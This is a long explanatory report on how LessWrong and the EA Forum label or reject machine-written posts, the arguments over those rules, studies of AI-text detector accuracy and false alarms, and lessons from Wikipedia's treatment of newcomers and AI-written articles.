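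The disclosure rule did not work, because a note could mean either very careful or very careless use of a model. Some authors who had used no model, or had used one only for research, added notes that the rule did not require. Others posted machine-written text with little effort and opened by stating that they had substantially edited it and endorsed every word. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* had predicted this a year earlier in its warning about disclaimers.

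Readers disliked the notes too. One objected to having to read a sentence about copy-editing before reaching the point of the post, and suspected that the Forum's warning box was scaring people into disclosing trivial uses. Another worried that authors would avoid useful ways of working, and write worse posts, so they wouldn't have to add the note. The moderator who had drafted the rule conceded that it was partly intended to make machine drafting slightly more burdensome, but expected that it would rarely make posts worse.

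On 3 July 2026 the moderators dropped the requirement. Software called Pangram, which they had already been using privately to settle doubtful cases, now scans every post, and the Forum assigns each one to one of four bands: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose bands over exact scores so that the system wouldn't depend on Pangram being completely accurate, and they set the boundaries so that some posts with a little machine-written text get no label. The system doesn't cover comments or short posts called quick takes, though the moderators would still like people to disclose machine-written text there.

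| | LessWrong since March 2026 | EA Forum since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies the label | The author | Software |
| What the label covers | The machine-written passage | The whole post |
| Light corrections by a model | Need no label | Probably produce no label |
| A post written wholly by a model | Must go in a block; moderators will probably reject it from a new user | Gets the top label; moderators will very likely move it off the front page |
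| Machine-written text the author has not marked | Leads to automatic rejection above a threshold | Leads to a label |
| An author who disagrees | Can message the team | Can email the moderators or report their own post |

A mistake by the software therefore harms an author more on LessWrong, where it can keep the post from appearing. The EA Forum also lets authors see their label while the post is a draft. That is fair to honest authors, but it lets dishonest ones keep changing words until the label disappears.

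The Forum does not appear to have revised the policy since, although not everyone is satisfied with the labels. One daily reader complained of 15 to 20 new posts a day, many of them long, vaguely titled, machine-written and by people who had just joined. This reader wanted to give real newcomers a chance but could no longer pick them out, and asked the moderators to delete the flagged posts or at least show the label in the list of posts. Someone who had been a member for about six years replied that such views were driving *them* away. They said they worked more than 60 hours a week and wrote slowly, so they often would not write up an idea unless they developed it with a chatbot. The head of the team that runs the Forum declined to set a general rule against machine-written posts and preferred to judge each case individually.

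### The argument from testimony

LessWrong's moderators drew much of their reasoning from *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by a user called TsviBT. The argument has four steps:

1. When people exchange words, they care mainly about the mind that produced them.
2. As of 2025, a language model's text has no such mind behind it.
3. Such text therefore cannot do the job that a person's words do.
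4. So nobody should share it as though a person had written it, and it is unwise to read it that way.

TsviBT argues that a reader's response to a text should depend on where it came from. This answers the objection that only the text matters, since two identical texts must have identical effects on a reader. When a person makes a claim, others can ask why that person is confident, watch their view change, trust them less if they turn out to be wrong, and trace the claim to its source. Suppose Carol tells David that Alice lies, and Bob tells him that Alice cheats. David may think he has two reasons to exclude Alice, but if Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, he has only one person's word. Machine-written text makes this tracing difficult because it tends to restate a general consensus without naming anyone who vouches for it.

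A commenter on the essay tested this with two imaginary posts. One is an easily checked 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture in number theory. The other collects Vietnam veterans' memories of human rights abuses. If a language model turns out to have produced both, the number is as valuable as ever, but the memories are worthless. Alignment research includes work of both kinds. A proof or a working program resembles the number. But when a researcher reports that an experiment failed twice before it worked, or judges a certain danger to be likely, readers rely on that person much as they would on a veteran. The first step is therefore right about much of what appears on these forums, but not all of it.

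The second step is easier to dispute. Commenters objected that chatbots already run code, look things up and correct themselves, which looks much like investigation. TsviBT replied that models lacked the deeper processes by which people form new concepts. Anyone relying on that reply must defend it again for each new generation of models.

For the moderators, it is enough that someone or something other than the poster produced the text, whether or not models have minds. TsviBT makes the same point in the essay, arguing that even if models had minds, their text would not be the *poster's* testimony. On this view, machine-written text is objectionable because it misinforms readers about what the poster believes, as plagiarism does, though without the theft. If a reader asks why the poster is so sure of some claim, the poster may have to admit that they never wrote the sentence and, on reflection,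 are not sure of it.

But if this is the objection, it applies equally to human ghostwriters. A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that busy senior researchers often talk through a subject with junior colleagues, who then write it up. The commenter saw no reason to treat a model more strictly. On LessWrong, another commenter was happy to apply the rule to both, and thought ghostwriters had never been a problem because they cost so much more than a few tokens. Academia usually handles this by naming the junior colleague as an author, and putting a model's text in a block labeled with its name serves much the same purpose.

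Raemon supported the policy for a different reason. Raemon cared most about an implied promise that each sentence is interesting and worth including, whoever's opinion it states. A person who has to write every sentence has some reason to leave out the dull ones, but an author using a model can add them with almost no effort. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about minds. It would no longer hold if models' sentences became reliably worth reading, and Raemon expected to reconsider when their writing improved.

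TsviBT also offers a practical version of the argument. If a model's text contains something surprising that the poster hasn't investigated, they don't know enough to publish it. If they have investigated it, they can write something better themselves. If the text contains nothing surprising, there is little reason to post it. The second claim is the weak one, because a person can understand a subject thoroughly and still lack the time, fluency or English to write about it well.

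### Dictation, translation and heavy editing

Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, raised one such case when the March 2026 policy came out. Nanda often dictates a full rough draft, gives the recording to Gemini with samples of earlier writing and instructions to preserve the author's voice, and then edits the result. Under the policy's definition, several of Nanda's widely read posts seemed to belong in blocks, which readers would take as a sign to skip them. If the rule had applied at the time, Nanda would have broken it or published elsewhere. Nanda suggested that authors choose a tag from a scale showing how much a model had contributed.

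Habryka replied that labelling a post as half machine-written would achieve almost nothing. Authors on LessWrong often write that something surprised them or felt wrong, and readers of such a post could not tell which of these reactions a person had really had. Nanda then proposed having authors declare that they stood by the content as much as if they had written every word. Habryka said this was roughly his own standard, but he did not trust people to apply it. He had been surprised by how badly they judged their own machine-edited text, and many of the new users who submitted worthless posts already made the same declaration.

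If an author can read a model's text closely and mean every sentence, it seems fair to treat the text as the author's testimony, just as a person who signs a letter that an assistant drafted is answerable for it. The dispute then becomes a factual one about how often authors manage this. In the same thread, another user who dictated posts and had Claude clean them up reported, two-thirds of the way through a long series, that the results were no worse than their normal writing. They later returned to say that the cleaned-up texts were basically useless and that they were replacing nearly every sentence. They mainly blamed their own dictation, which had left out too much for anyone else to follow, but it had taken them most of a series to notice. On another occasion, a user posted a model's version of their own comment as an improvement, reread it after others objected, and agreed that it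 was worse. Two cases prove little, but both people were experienced users who had looked at the text and approved it.

Habryka eventually ruled that Nanda's posts needed no blocks. He had not been thinking of transcription when he considered the policy, and he was fine with light editing afterwards and with moving sections around on a model's advice. He said editing becomes heavy somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs. He added that none of Nanda's posts had struck him as machine-written, and the site's detector had scored all four posts Nanda linked at zero.

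That last reason fits badly with the argument from testimony, whose premise is that identical texts can differ in value because of how people produced them. Detectors and moderators can judge only the text. If passing both is enough, LessWrong's rule is in practice about how posts sound, as one critic of the policy complained. The moderators could answer that they cannot observe how anyone writes, and that a model's style is the best available sign that nobody thought hard about the words. This is a reasonable defence, but the written policy treats a model's wording as a problem in itself, not just as evidence of one.

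Machine translation is harder to classify, because the author has done all the thinking but a model has chosen the English words. The March policy does not mention it. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* advises against it, because the model translates into its own style and readers then suspect that the model has flattered the author into a delusion. Instead, the piece recommends writing in broken English and using a model only to correct obvious typing errors. The EA Forum's moderators are more permissive, and consider it good use when a non-native speaker has a model redraft a post and adds a note about it. One reader there still preferred grammatical mistakes to a mixture of the author's ideas and vaguely similar ones from the model.

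Vouching is also difficult for these authors. A model may turn "might" into "will", or add a qualification that the author never intended, and the people who most need a translation are the least able to catch such changes. Writing in imperfect English instead also has a drawback, since moderators who read quickly already tend to take clumsy prose as a sign of clumsy thinking.

When a model helps edit a post heavily, it matters who makes the changes. The March announcement warns that models often change a sentence's meaning when they rephrase it, and that authors miss this because they skim the prose. One commenter avoids the problem by asking a model for suggestions and typing in whatever seems right, never pasting its text. A moderator agreed that this was fine, and said the new editor lets models comment on drafts for this purpose. Alignment researchers regularly have to convey exactly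 how sure they are, and an EA Forum author who had combined the best parts of their own draft of a story and Claude's redraft thought models were least likely to help when this was important.

Readers can still value machine-written text that a person has heavily edited. In 2025 LessWrong's moderators featured a post by Buck, who then disclosed that Claude Opus 4.1 had generated the text and that he had substantially edited it. A commenter singled out two sentences as testimony that a model could not give, one of them about Buck's teenage years online. When Buck published his original draft, it contained both sentences word for word. Regular readers also praise posts by Jan Kulveit, who writes with models so closely that nobody could divide the result into human and machine blocks. One admirer suggested putting each of these posts in a single block marked as mixed. The moderators said they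 were thinking about finer labels but worried that more categories would confuse people.

### Objections to the rules

Many complaints were about how vague the policy is. It depends on whether a model has "substantially" edited a text, and the footnote to that word reads "We'll know it when we see it." One user feared that even a useful term picked up from a chatbot would now need a label. Habryka answered that the rule against borrowing language meant whole phrases, such as the headings chatbots often write, and encouraged people to talk to models a great deal while working on a post. Writers who are unsure can ask the team to check a post before they publish it, and can get permission to leave out the blocks. In practice, only people who read the comments under announcements know about this offer. Nanda had asked the moderators to reword the policy itself, which would help everyone else.

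A critic of the March policy also argued that it rewards rule-breakers, because scrupulous authors will give up a tool that saves them time while unscrupulous ones keep using it and write a growing share of the posts. The EA Forum's experience with disclosure supports part of this argument, since the conscientious authors there were the ones who disclosed too much. Automatic checks reduce the unfairness because they apply to everyone, but only to the extent that they catch authors who try to evade them. The next section examines the detector's accuracy.

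Other users would rather leave the matter to votes. One EA Forum user argued that readers can skim a weak post and move on, and that a post with little karma soon disappears from view. The moderators replied that these posts look good until they are read closely, so skimming does not expose them. Some evidence also suggests that voters are easy to impress. Raemon had seen clearly machine-written, worthless posts reach about 20 karma. A LessWrong user who relied on Claude to put their thoughts into ordinary language compared two of their own comments in one discussion, and the one written with Claude had 13 upvotes while the one written alone had one. Claude may have made a good point easier to follow, or voters may have been rewarding polish, and the votes alone don't show which. A reader who supported labels added that votes can settle whether an argument is good but don't show whose words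 it is written in.

The same critic later suggested a karma threshold that would let people with a record of good posts use models freely, but not newcomers. This is appealing because most of the flood comes from newcomers, but it would formally restore the double standard that the moderators had just called bad in their own enforcement. Habryka also said that users with high karma misjudged their machine-edited text less often than new users did, but still too often. Raemon was more sympathetic, and would have trusted a model's text mainly from people who had written, or obviously could write, several posts with over 100 karma. Even then, Raemon worried that relying on models might slowly damage their reasoning.

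A karma threshold would also not help a capable outside researcher, who starts with no karma and may have the best reasons for wanting help with writing. One user worried that the labels would discourage people from trying to automate alignment research. Habryka replied by pointing to the list of rejected posts and asking whether anyone who had read it would want unlabeled model-written text on the site.

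## How reliably machine-written text can be detected

LessWrong now uses a detector's score to reject posts, and the EA Forum uses one to label them. A detector can err by flagging text a person wrote (a false alarm) or by missing text a model wrote.

### From predictable words to trained classifiers

Many early detectors measured how predictable a text was. A language model assigns each word a probability, given the words before it, and a text's perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. A perplexity of 20 means the next word was on average as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely ones. Language models tend to generate likely words, so these detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of machine writing.

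But people write predictably too, especially in a second language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of them as machine-written, compared with about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. The 18 that all seven flagged had markedly lower perplexity than the rest.

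Pangram, the detector that the EA Forum uses, is a neural network trained to tell human texts from machine-written ones, and it doesn't measure perplexity. Its developers collect human texts and have language models write a counterpart to each one with closely matching content, so the network can't rely on the subject and has to pick up differences in the writing. Most pairs are easy, so the network soon stops improving. To reduce false alarms, the developers then run it on a large pool of human texts, find the ones it wrongly flags, add these and new machine-written counterparts to the training set, and train it again, as *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) explains. GPTZero, a competitor, still relies on perplexity and on how much it varies within a text, according to the research group Epoch AI.

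A detector returns a score, and someone has to choose the cut-offs for classifying text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), for example, classifies text as human if the EditLens detector scores it below 0.16, machine-generated if the score is above 0.63, and machine-edited if it is in between. Raising a cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses.

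A detector's score often looks like a probability but may not be one. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) points out that "98% AI-generated" might mean the share of sentences that look machine-written, a percentile, or a measure of similarity. Even a true probability would hold only where machine-written text is as common as it was in the data the developers used for calibration.

### Tests of the software

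*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels and résumés, and on matching passages from four language models. Pangram flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of the machine-written ones. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, had false-alarm rates of up to about 2.4%. An older open-source detector flagged between 31% and 78% of the human text, so a forum's choice of detector matters a great deal.

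These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy a forum could expect, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's cut-off separately for each genre, picking the one that best distinguished human from machine text in the passages they were testing. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A forum has to choose its cut-off without knowing which passages are machine-written. Still, Pangram also made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages when Jabarian and Imas fixed the cut-off in advance. Their business school, Chicago Booth, reports that the commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words, and many forum comments are that short.

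Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on 495 passages written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as machine-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. When three recent models wrote from a short, plain prompt, no detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages. On a set designed to be harder, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages overall and 24% to 29% of the scientific ones, which are the closest of the three genres to alignment research.

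The larger the sample, the more tightly a result of zero false alarms limits the true rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false alarms from Pangram or GPTZero in 200 human texts, a quarter of them Reddit posts, which rules out only rates above roughly 1.5%. Epoch AI's 495 passages rule out rates above about 0.6%.

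*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) had a much larger sample. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people as machine-written, so its false-positive rate on similar texts is probably below 0.03%. It missed about 3% of fully machine-written texts. One author works at Pangram Labs, but the general-purpose models tested did about as well with only a prompt. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one human text, and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged about one in a thousand. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

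Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran detectors on essays that applicants to an American master's programme had submitted from 2020 to 2022, almost certainly without a chatbot's help. An older version of Pangram labelled up to 0.1% of them "AI", depending on the year. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports a much lower false positive rate for academic essays, 1 in 25,000. At a rate of 0.1%, Desai and colleagues should have seen about ten false alarms, but they saw none. The newer version may be better, or some applicants may have used machine translation, which already existed in 2020.

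Pangram can also label a text "mixed", meaning that a person and a model both contributed. When Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" as a positive result, the false-alarm rate rose to between 1.4% and 2.8%, so a forum's false-alarm rate depends partly on how it treats that label. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) concludes that false alarms remain a major problem even for Pangram, particularly under definitions of AI text that do not depend on the text's origin.

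### Experienced and inexperienced readers

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid nine people to judge nonfiction articles. Four of them rarely used language models, or never used them for writing. On a first batch of 60 articles, half of them written by humans, these four caught 57% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagged about half of the human-written ones. They did about as well as chance, though they were quite confident in their judgments.

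The other five frequently used language models for writing. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles, a machine-written one that they took for human. Individually they were less reliable, on average catching 87% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagging 5.6% of the human ones, with false-alarm rates from 1.3% to 12%. A majority vote of five readers at $2 each costs $10 per article, which is a lot for a forum where attention is already scarce.

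Moderators who see machine-written posts every day probably resemble the experienced group, though professional reading alone may not be enough to learn to recognize machine-written text. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to each read up to 100 essays and rate how likely each essay was to be machine-written. In about 70% of pairs containing one essay that GPTZero labeled machine-written and one it labeled human-written, the officers gave the first a higher rating.

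### Why detectors age

OpenAI released a new model, o1-pro, while Russell and colleagues were running their experiments. The detector GPTZero had caught at least 97% of the articles by earlier models but caught only 77% of o1-pro's. Another detector, Pangram, still caught all 30 of the o1-pro articles. One experienced reader's detection rate fell from at least 87% to 17%.

Schnell gives a formula that shows what could go wrong in the longer run. Let P_H(*x*) and P_A(*x*) be the probabilities that a person and a model produce the text *x*. If half of all texts come from each, the lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

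½ × [1 − TV], where TV = ½ × Σ |P_H(*x*) − P_A(*x*)|.

TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if people and models never produce the same text and 0 if models produce each text as often as people do. Pangram's results in the test by Desai and colleagues imply a TV of at least 0.97 for those texts, so human and machine writing hardly overlap at present. But developers keep changing their models, and people who read a lot of machine-written prose may start to write like it. If the overlap grows, the lowest possible error rate rises, and retraining a detector can't bring its error rate below that limit.

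Developers can also update a detector without notice, as Epoch AI warns, and guidance from the University of Kentucky says that accuracy can change well within a semester. LessWrong and the EA Forum could track their detectors' false-alarm rates by regularly running them on posts from before 2022, which people almost certainly wrote. The measured rates would probably be somewhat too low, since developers may have trained the detectors on those same public posts.

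### Writers working in a second language

Newer tests have not reproduced the 2023 result. About half of the applicants in the admissions study came from abroad, and Isley and colleagues found no sign that the detectors wrongly flagged them, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram on 657 essays by English learners, and it flagged none of them. Schnell also cites a study of essays for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, in which detectors built for that test showed no bias against non-native writers. Other detectors may still be biased, because error rates depend on the detector and the kind of writing.

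Even a perfect detector would flag a larger share of non-native writers, because more of them use models. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. On a forum, the burden on these writers now comes mainly from the rule about wording, so better software won't remove it.

### A thousand posts

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts, 700 written by people and 300 by models. For Pangram, the table below uses the highest false-alarm rates from the admissions essays, which are 0.1% when only the "AI" label counts as a flag and 2.8% when "mixed" counts too. It assumes that Pangram catches 97% of machine-written posts in both cases. For the readers, it uses the rates that Russell and colleagues measured.

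| Who or what flags posts | Human-written posts flagged, of 700 | Machine-written posts flagged, of 300 | Share of flags that are wrong | The same share if models wrote only 50 of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, "AI" label only | about 1 | 291 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" label | 20 | 291 | 6% | 35% |
| One experienced reader | 39 | 261 | 13% | 55% |
| One inexperienced reader | 362 | 170 | 68% | 95% |

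Of every thousand people who write their own posts, Pangram would wrongly flag 1 under the strict rule and 28 under the wider one, and an experienced reader would wrongly flag 56. These rates don't depend on how many machine-written posts arrive, but the share of flags that are wrong rises as such posts become rarer. Where they are rare, as they may be among a forum's established users, more than a third of the flags under the wider rule would be wrong.

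Regular contributors also risk a false alarm every time they post. Under the wider rule, Pangram flagged at least one of roughly five essays from 6% to 12% of applicants, close to what random false alarms would produce. At a false alarm rate of 2.8% per post, an honest author has about an even chance of at least one false alarm in 25 posts, compared with about 2.5% at a rate of 0.1%.

A forum could reduce false alarms by acting only when two different detectors agree. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applied an open version of Pangram and a detector based on predictability to 1.77 million web pages from before 2022. Both flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If mistakes are unrelated, two detectors that each wrongly flag 2.8% of human-written posts would both flag fewer than one in a thousand. However, for the expected overlap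 to be as large as 5,422, at least one of the detectors must have flagged more than 5% of these human-written pages, far more than in the tests on cleaner text.

### What a score is evidence of

A high detector score is good evidence that a model chose the words, but much weaker evidence about where the ideas came from. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) had a model rewrite 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 to improve the prose. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the rewrites, although the research was the same. *IdeaLens* (2026) had people retell, in their own words, stories that a model had invented. Pangram flagged 8% of the retellings.

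Software can now guess at the source of the ideas too, and GPT-6.1 Sol was right about 90% of the time in tests by Desai and colleagues. But no score shows whether an author understands and endorses what a post claims, because an author may thoroughly understand an idea that a model suggested or misunderstand their own. A model drafted parts of *Who Wrote This?*, and Schnell then rewrote most sections, corrected the mathematics and took full responsibility for the result. A detector could not confirm any of this from the final wording.

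Schnell suggests questioning the author, since a finished text can't answer follow-up questions. An instructor can ask a student to defend a step or apply the argument to a new case. A moderator can do the same, but this takes much more effort than getting a detector score, and a newcomer who replies in writing can pass the question to a chatbot.

A detector's score also doesn't measure whether the work is good. The machine-written admissions essays were better on average than the others by the study's measure of quality. On a forum where most machine-written submissions are worthless, a high score does make a post more likely to be worthless, but only because of who has been submitting lately, and it misleads moderators about the exceptions. Labels may mislead readers in the same way. The admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they believed were machine-written, even when Isley and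 colleagues controlled for the essays' measured quality and for whether GPTZero attributed them to a model.

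## Wikipedia: self-made rules, lost newcomers and machine-written articles

LessWrong and the EA Forum have been dealing with a surge of newcomers for about three years. English Wikipedia had one between 2004 and 2007, long enough ago that researchers have measured what happened to the newcomers. Its monthly contributors rose from six in January 2001 to 191,138 in March 2007, according to *Building Governance Capability in Online Social Production* (Aaltonen and Lanzara, 2015). Since late 2022, its editors have also had to deal with machine-written text. They made most of the rules for handling both problems themselves.

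### How well Ostrom's principles fit

For *Decentralization in Wikipedia Governance* (2009), Forte, Larco and Bruckman interviewed 20 people who had held various responsibilities on English Wikipedia. They found highly refined policies and software that supports discussion and consensus. Governance was becoming less centralised as the community grew, which is what theories of the commons developed for offline settings predict. Much of the local work happens in WikiProjects, groups of editors who look after one subject, such as military history. These groups correspond to Ostrom's nested enterprises.

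This self-government can be quite formal, as when editors choose featured articles, the ones they consider Wikipedia's best. An editor nominates an article, others review it against written criteria, and a coordinator judges whether they agree. The wiki software requires none of these steps. Editors built the procedure on pages that anyone could change, combining a conventional workflow with open contribution.

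Monitoring is the principle that Wikipedia meets best. The software keeps every past version of a page, so any editor can inspect a change and undo it. Sanctions are graduated, and editors receive warnings before an administrator (an editor with extra powers) blocks their account. Wikipedians also have the right to organise, since the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, mostly lets them set the rules for articles. In June 2025 the Foundation began testing machine-written article summaries. One editor called this a "ghastly idea", many others agreed, and the Foundation halted the plan the same month.

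Wikipedia's boundaries are less clear. It has strict rules about what belongs in an article, but almost anyone may edit one. People also don't have to contribute in proportion to what they take. Reading without contributing does no harm, but an editor who adds careless text takes up the time of those who repair it. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors take enough care that others don't have to clean up after them. This custom depends on newcomers learning it.

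Wikipedia's methods of collective choice and conflict resolution worked well while the site was growing but came under strain later. Safner treats Wikipedia as a success that should not exist according to formal theory, because people have little reason to provide a public good for free. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, Shaw and Hill note that many successful projects like Wikipedia have deeply entrenched leaders and that a small group makes a very large share of the contributions.

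### Good newcomers who did not stay

The best-known study of this strain is *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2012). Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues count a registered user as active in any month with at least five edits. By that measure, the number of active Wikipedia editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell for years.

Halfaker and colleagues doubt the suggestion that the encyclopedia needed fewer editors because it was nearly finished, since only 0.36% of articles had a "good" rating. Another possibility was that later newcomers were worse, much as Ruby suspected on LessWrong. To test this, the researchers drew 100 newcomers at random from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Five raters, three of them volunteer Wikipedians, reviewed each newcomer's first editing session without knowing when it took place. They sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals,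 those who did damage for fun, those who tried but didn't succeed, and those who made valuable contributions.

The raters often disagreed over the four categories, so the study uses a simpler division between good faith (the last two) and bad faith (the first two). With this division, 93.6% of ratings matched the group's. The share of newcomers rated as good-faith fell from 92% in early 2005 to 80% in early 2006, then stayed fairly steady. The number of active editors began to decline about a year after this drop, so a continuing fall in newcomers' quality can't explain that decline.

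Wikipedia's treatment of good-faith newcomers changed. In the first half of 2006, 6.1% of them had at least one first-session edit reverted, meaning that another editor restored the page to its earlier state. A year later, 18.2% did. Over the same year, the share still editing two to six months after their first session fell from 25.6% to 11.7%, and it never recovered. The raters' impression was that most of the rejections came from misunderstandings about the community's norms.

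Each percentage is based on about 80 people, so the drop in survival is from roughly 20 newcomers to nine. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but chance is an unlikely explanation because survival didn't recover in later years.

The rise in first-session reverts also seems too small to explain most of the fall in survival. The share of good-faith newcomers who had an edit reverted rose by 12 percentage points. If a quarter of those additional newcomers would otherwise have stayed, and all of them left, survival would have fallen by about three points, but it fell by 14. Deleted articles and later rejections could account for more of the fall. In the study's statistical model, survival also declined over time for reasons separate from rejection.

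That model compares people who joined in the same year, made a similar number of first edits, and were alike in whether they had received a message from another editor. Good-faith newcomers who had been reverted had about 0.6 times the odds of surviving, and those whose new article had been deleted had less than half the odds. This does not prove that rejection drove them away, because the good-faith group includes people who were trying and failing, some of whom might have given up anyway.

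### Tools that reject faster than people can answer

As contributions multiplied, volunteers wrote software to find bad ones. Some programs act without human approval. One of them, ClueBot NG, was reverting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month by 2012, typically within five seconds. Other tools leave the decision to a person but make it very quick. Huggle queues suspicious edits and lets an editor approve or reject each with one click. Twinkle adds buttons to Wikipedia's ordinary pages, including one that sends a prewritten warning.

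Halfaker and colleagues found that tools accounted for none of the reverts of good-faith newcomers in early 2006 and 40% by 2010. The share of new users' first messages that came from tools also grew, reaching three-quarters by mid-2008.

Wikipedia has a long-standing custom for handling disagreements. An editor makes a change boldly, another reverts it, and the two discuss it on the article's talk page. The researchers looked for cases where a newcomer started such a discussion within a week of being reverted, and checked whether the other editor replied within another week.

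| How the experienced editor reverted the newcomer | Share who replied on the talk page |
|---|---|
| By hand | 67% in 2005, 56% in 2010 |
| With Twinkle | 53% |
| With Rollback, a button for undoing edits in bulk | About 30% |
| With Huggle | 7% |
| A bot working alone | None of the major bots could reply |

Twinkle users replied almost as often as people who reverted by hand, so software does not by itself end conversation. Huggle users may have moved on to the next edit in the queue. Newcomers tried to start a discussion with a bot 2,250 times.

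Among all newcomers, a revert roughly halved the odds that they kept editing, and a revert made through a tool roughly halved those odds again. For good-faith newcomers, the estimated effect of tools is much larger, but so uncertain that it could be anything from almost nothing to almost total. The researchers acknowledge that without these tools, volunteers would have spent far more time protecting the encyclopedia. They object that a tool with two buttons, accept and reject, discourages volunteers from rewriting clumsy contributions, as they used to do.

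### Rules that stopped changing

Newcomers also found it harder to change the rules that others applied to them. In 2005 Wikipedia introduced a formal process for proposing policies. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposals that year and 24 of 348 the next. By 2011, the number of proposals had fallen to 16 a year.

Many editors wrote essays instead, which offer advice that nobody has to follow. In 2006, 22% of new essays had started as failed proposals. Existing policies also became harder to edit, especially for newcomers. On policy pages, the odds of being reverted were about 1.3 times as high for an editor who had joined a week earlier as for one who had joined a year earlier. Experienced editors may have made better changes, which could explain this gap, but the odds of a revert also rose over the years among editors with the same experience.

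As a result, Wikipedia followed Ostrom's principle of collective choice less closely. Users still made the rules, but early users had made most of them. The same could happen on LessWrong, because newcomers there can comment on a policy but the moderators write it.

### The same decline on other wikis

Wikipedia is unusual, so its history might not apply to other communities. *Revisiting “The Rise and Decline” in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, 2018) repeated most of the analysis on 769 wikis hosted by Wikia, now called Fandom, many of them about games and popular culture. The average wiki grew for three or four years and then declined. Fewer newcomers stayed as a wiki aged. Newcomers whose edits were reverted were less likely to stay, by about as much as on Wikipedia. Policy pages also became harder to change, as they had on Wikipedia.

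The Wikia communities started in different years, so the researchers could separate the effects of a community's age from those of the date. The communities declined at a similar age but at different times. This makes it less likely that Wikipedia declined because Facebook and smartphones, which were on the rise at the time, drew volunteers away.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues had too few bot reverts to estimate the effect of automation, and they did not separate good-faith newcomers from others. They warn against reading their results as causal. Rejection was much rarer on the wikis they studied than on Wikipedia. It rose in a wiki's first year, levelled off, and rose again in about the fourth year, around the time the number of editors began to fall. If rejection were the main cause of the decline, one might expect the second rise to come clearly before the decline.

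Other evidence suggests that such communities tend to peak and shrink for reasons nobody fully understands. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's own newspaper, reported that the number of contributors was shrinking in most of the large language editions. The University of Washington's *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites* describes later work by Hill's team, which found that contributions to successful sites rose steeply and then gradually declined after five to seven years. In *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018), the Community Data Science Collective's summary of the Wikia study, the researchers say that no existing work, including their own, explains the pattern satisfactorily. Harsh treatment of newcomers probably contributed to Wikipedia's decline, but gentler treatment might not have prevented it.

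Evidence on remedies is encouraging but thinner. Halfaker and colleagues found that good-faith newcomers who received a message from another editor had about twice the odds of staying, though this may be partly because people who edit for longer have more time to receive a message. They also cite research in which personal welcomes worked better than standard ones, and a study that found Wikipedia's mentoring schemes failed to serve most newcomers. The Citizens and Technology Lab's *Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* (2026) reports that experiments with a project mentoring first-time photographers led to more than 2,000 photographs that people would not otherwise have published that year. Photographs may be an easier case than articles, since a beginner can take a useful picture without knowing Wikipedia's rules.

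### Finding machine-written articles

Researchers at Princeton University estimated in October 2024 that about 5% of 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles from that August were made with AI. Some promoted businesses or political interests. Others covered harmless topics, and their authors had probably used a model only for help with the writing. If the method wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, nearly 30 of the roughly 150 flagged articles would be human-written. The estimate also leaves out machine-written passages in older articles, and it is more than two years old.

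Volunteers had already begun looking for such articles. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an automated French summary of an interview in *IEEE Spectrum*, dates the effort to December 2023. Several editors were comparing odd articles on Wikipedia's chat server and noticed the same patterns in all of them. The articles gave places a "rich cultural heritage", used the phrase "as a testament", and ended with a conclusion, which encyclopedia entries do not need. The editors, including Ellia Lebleu, a doctoral student in AI, founded WikiProject AI Cleanup.

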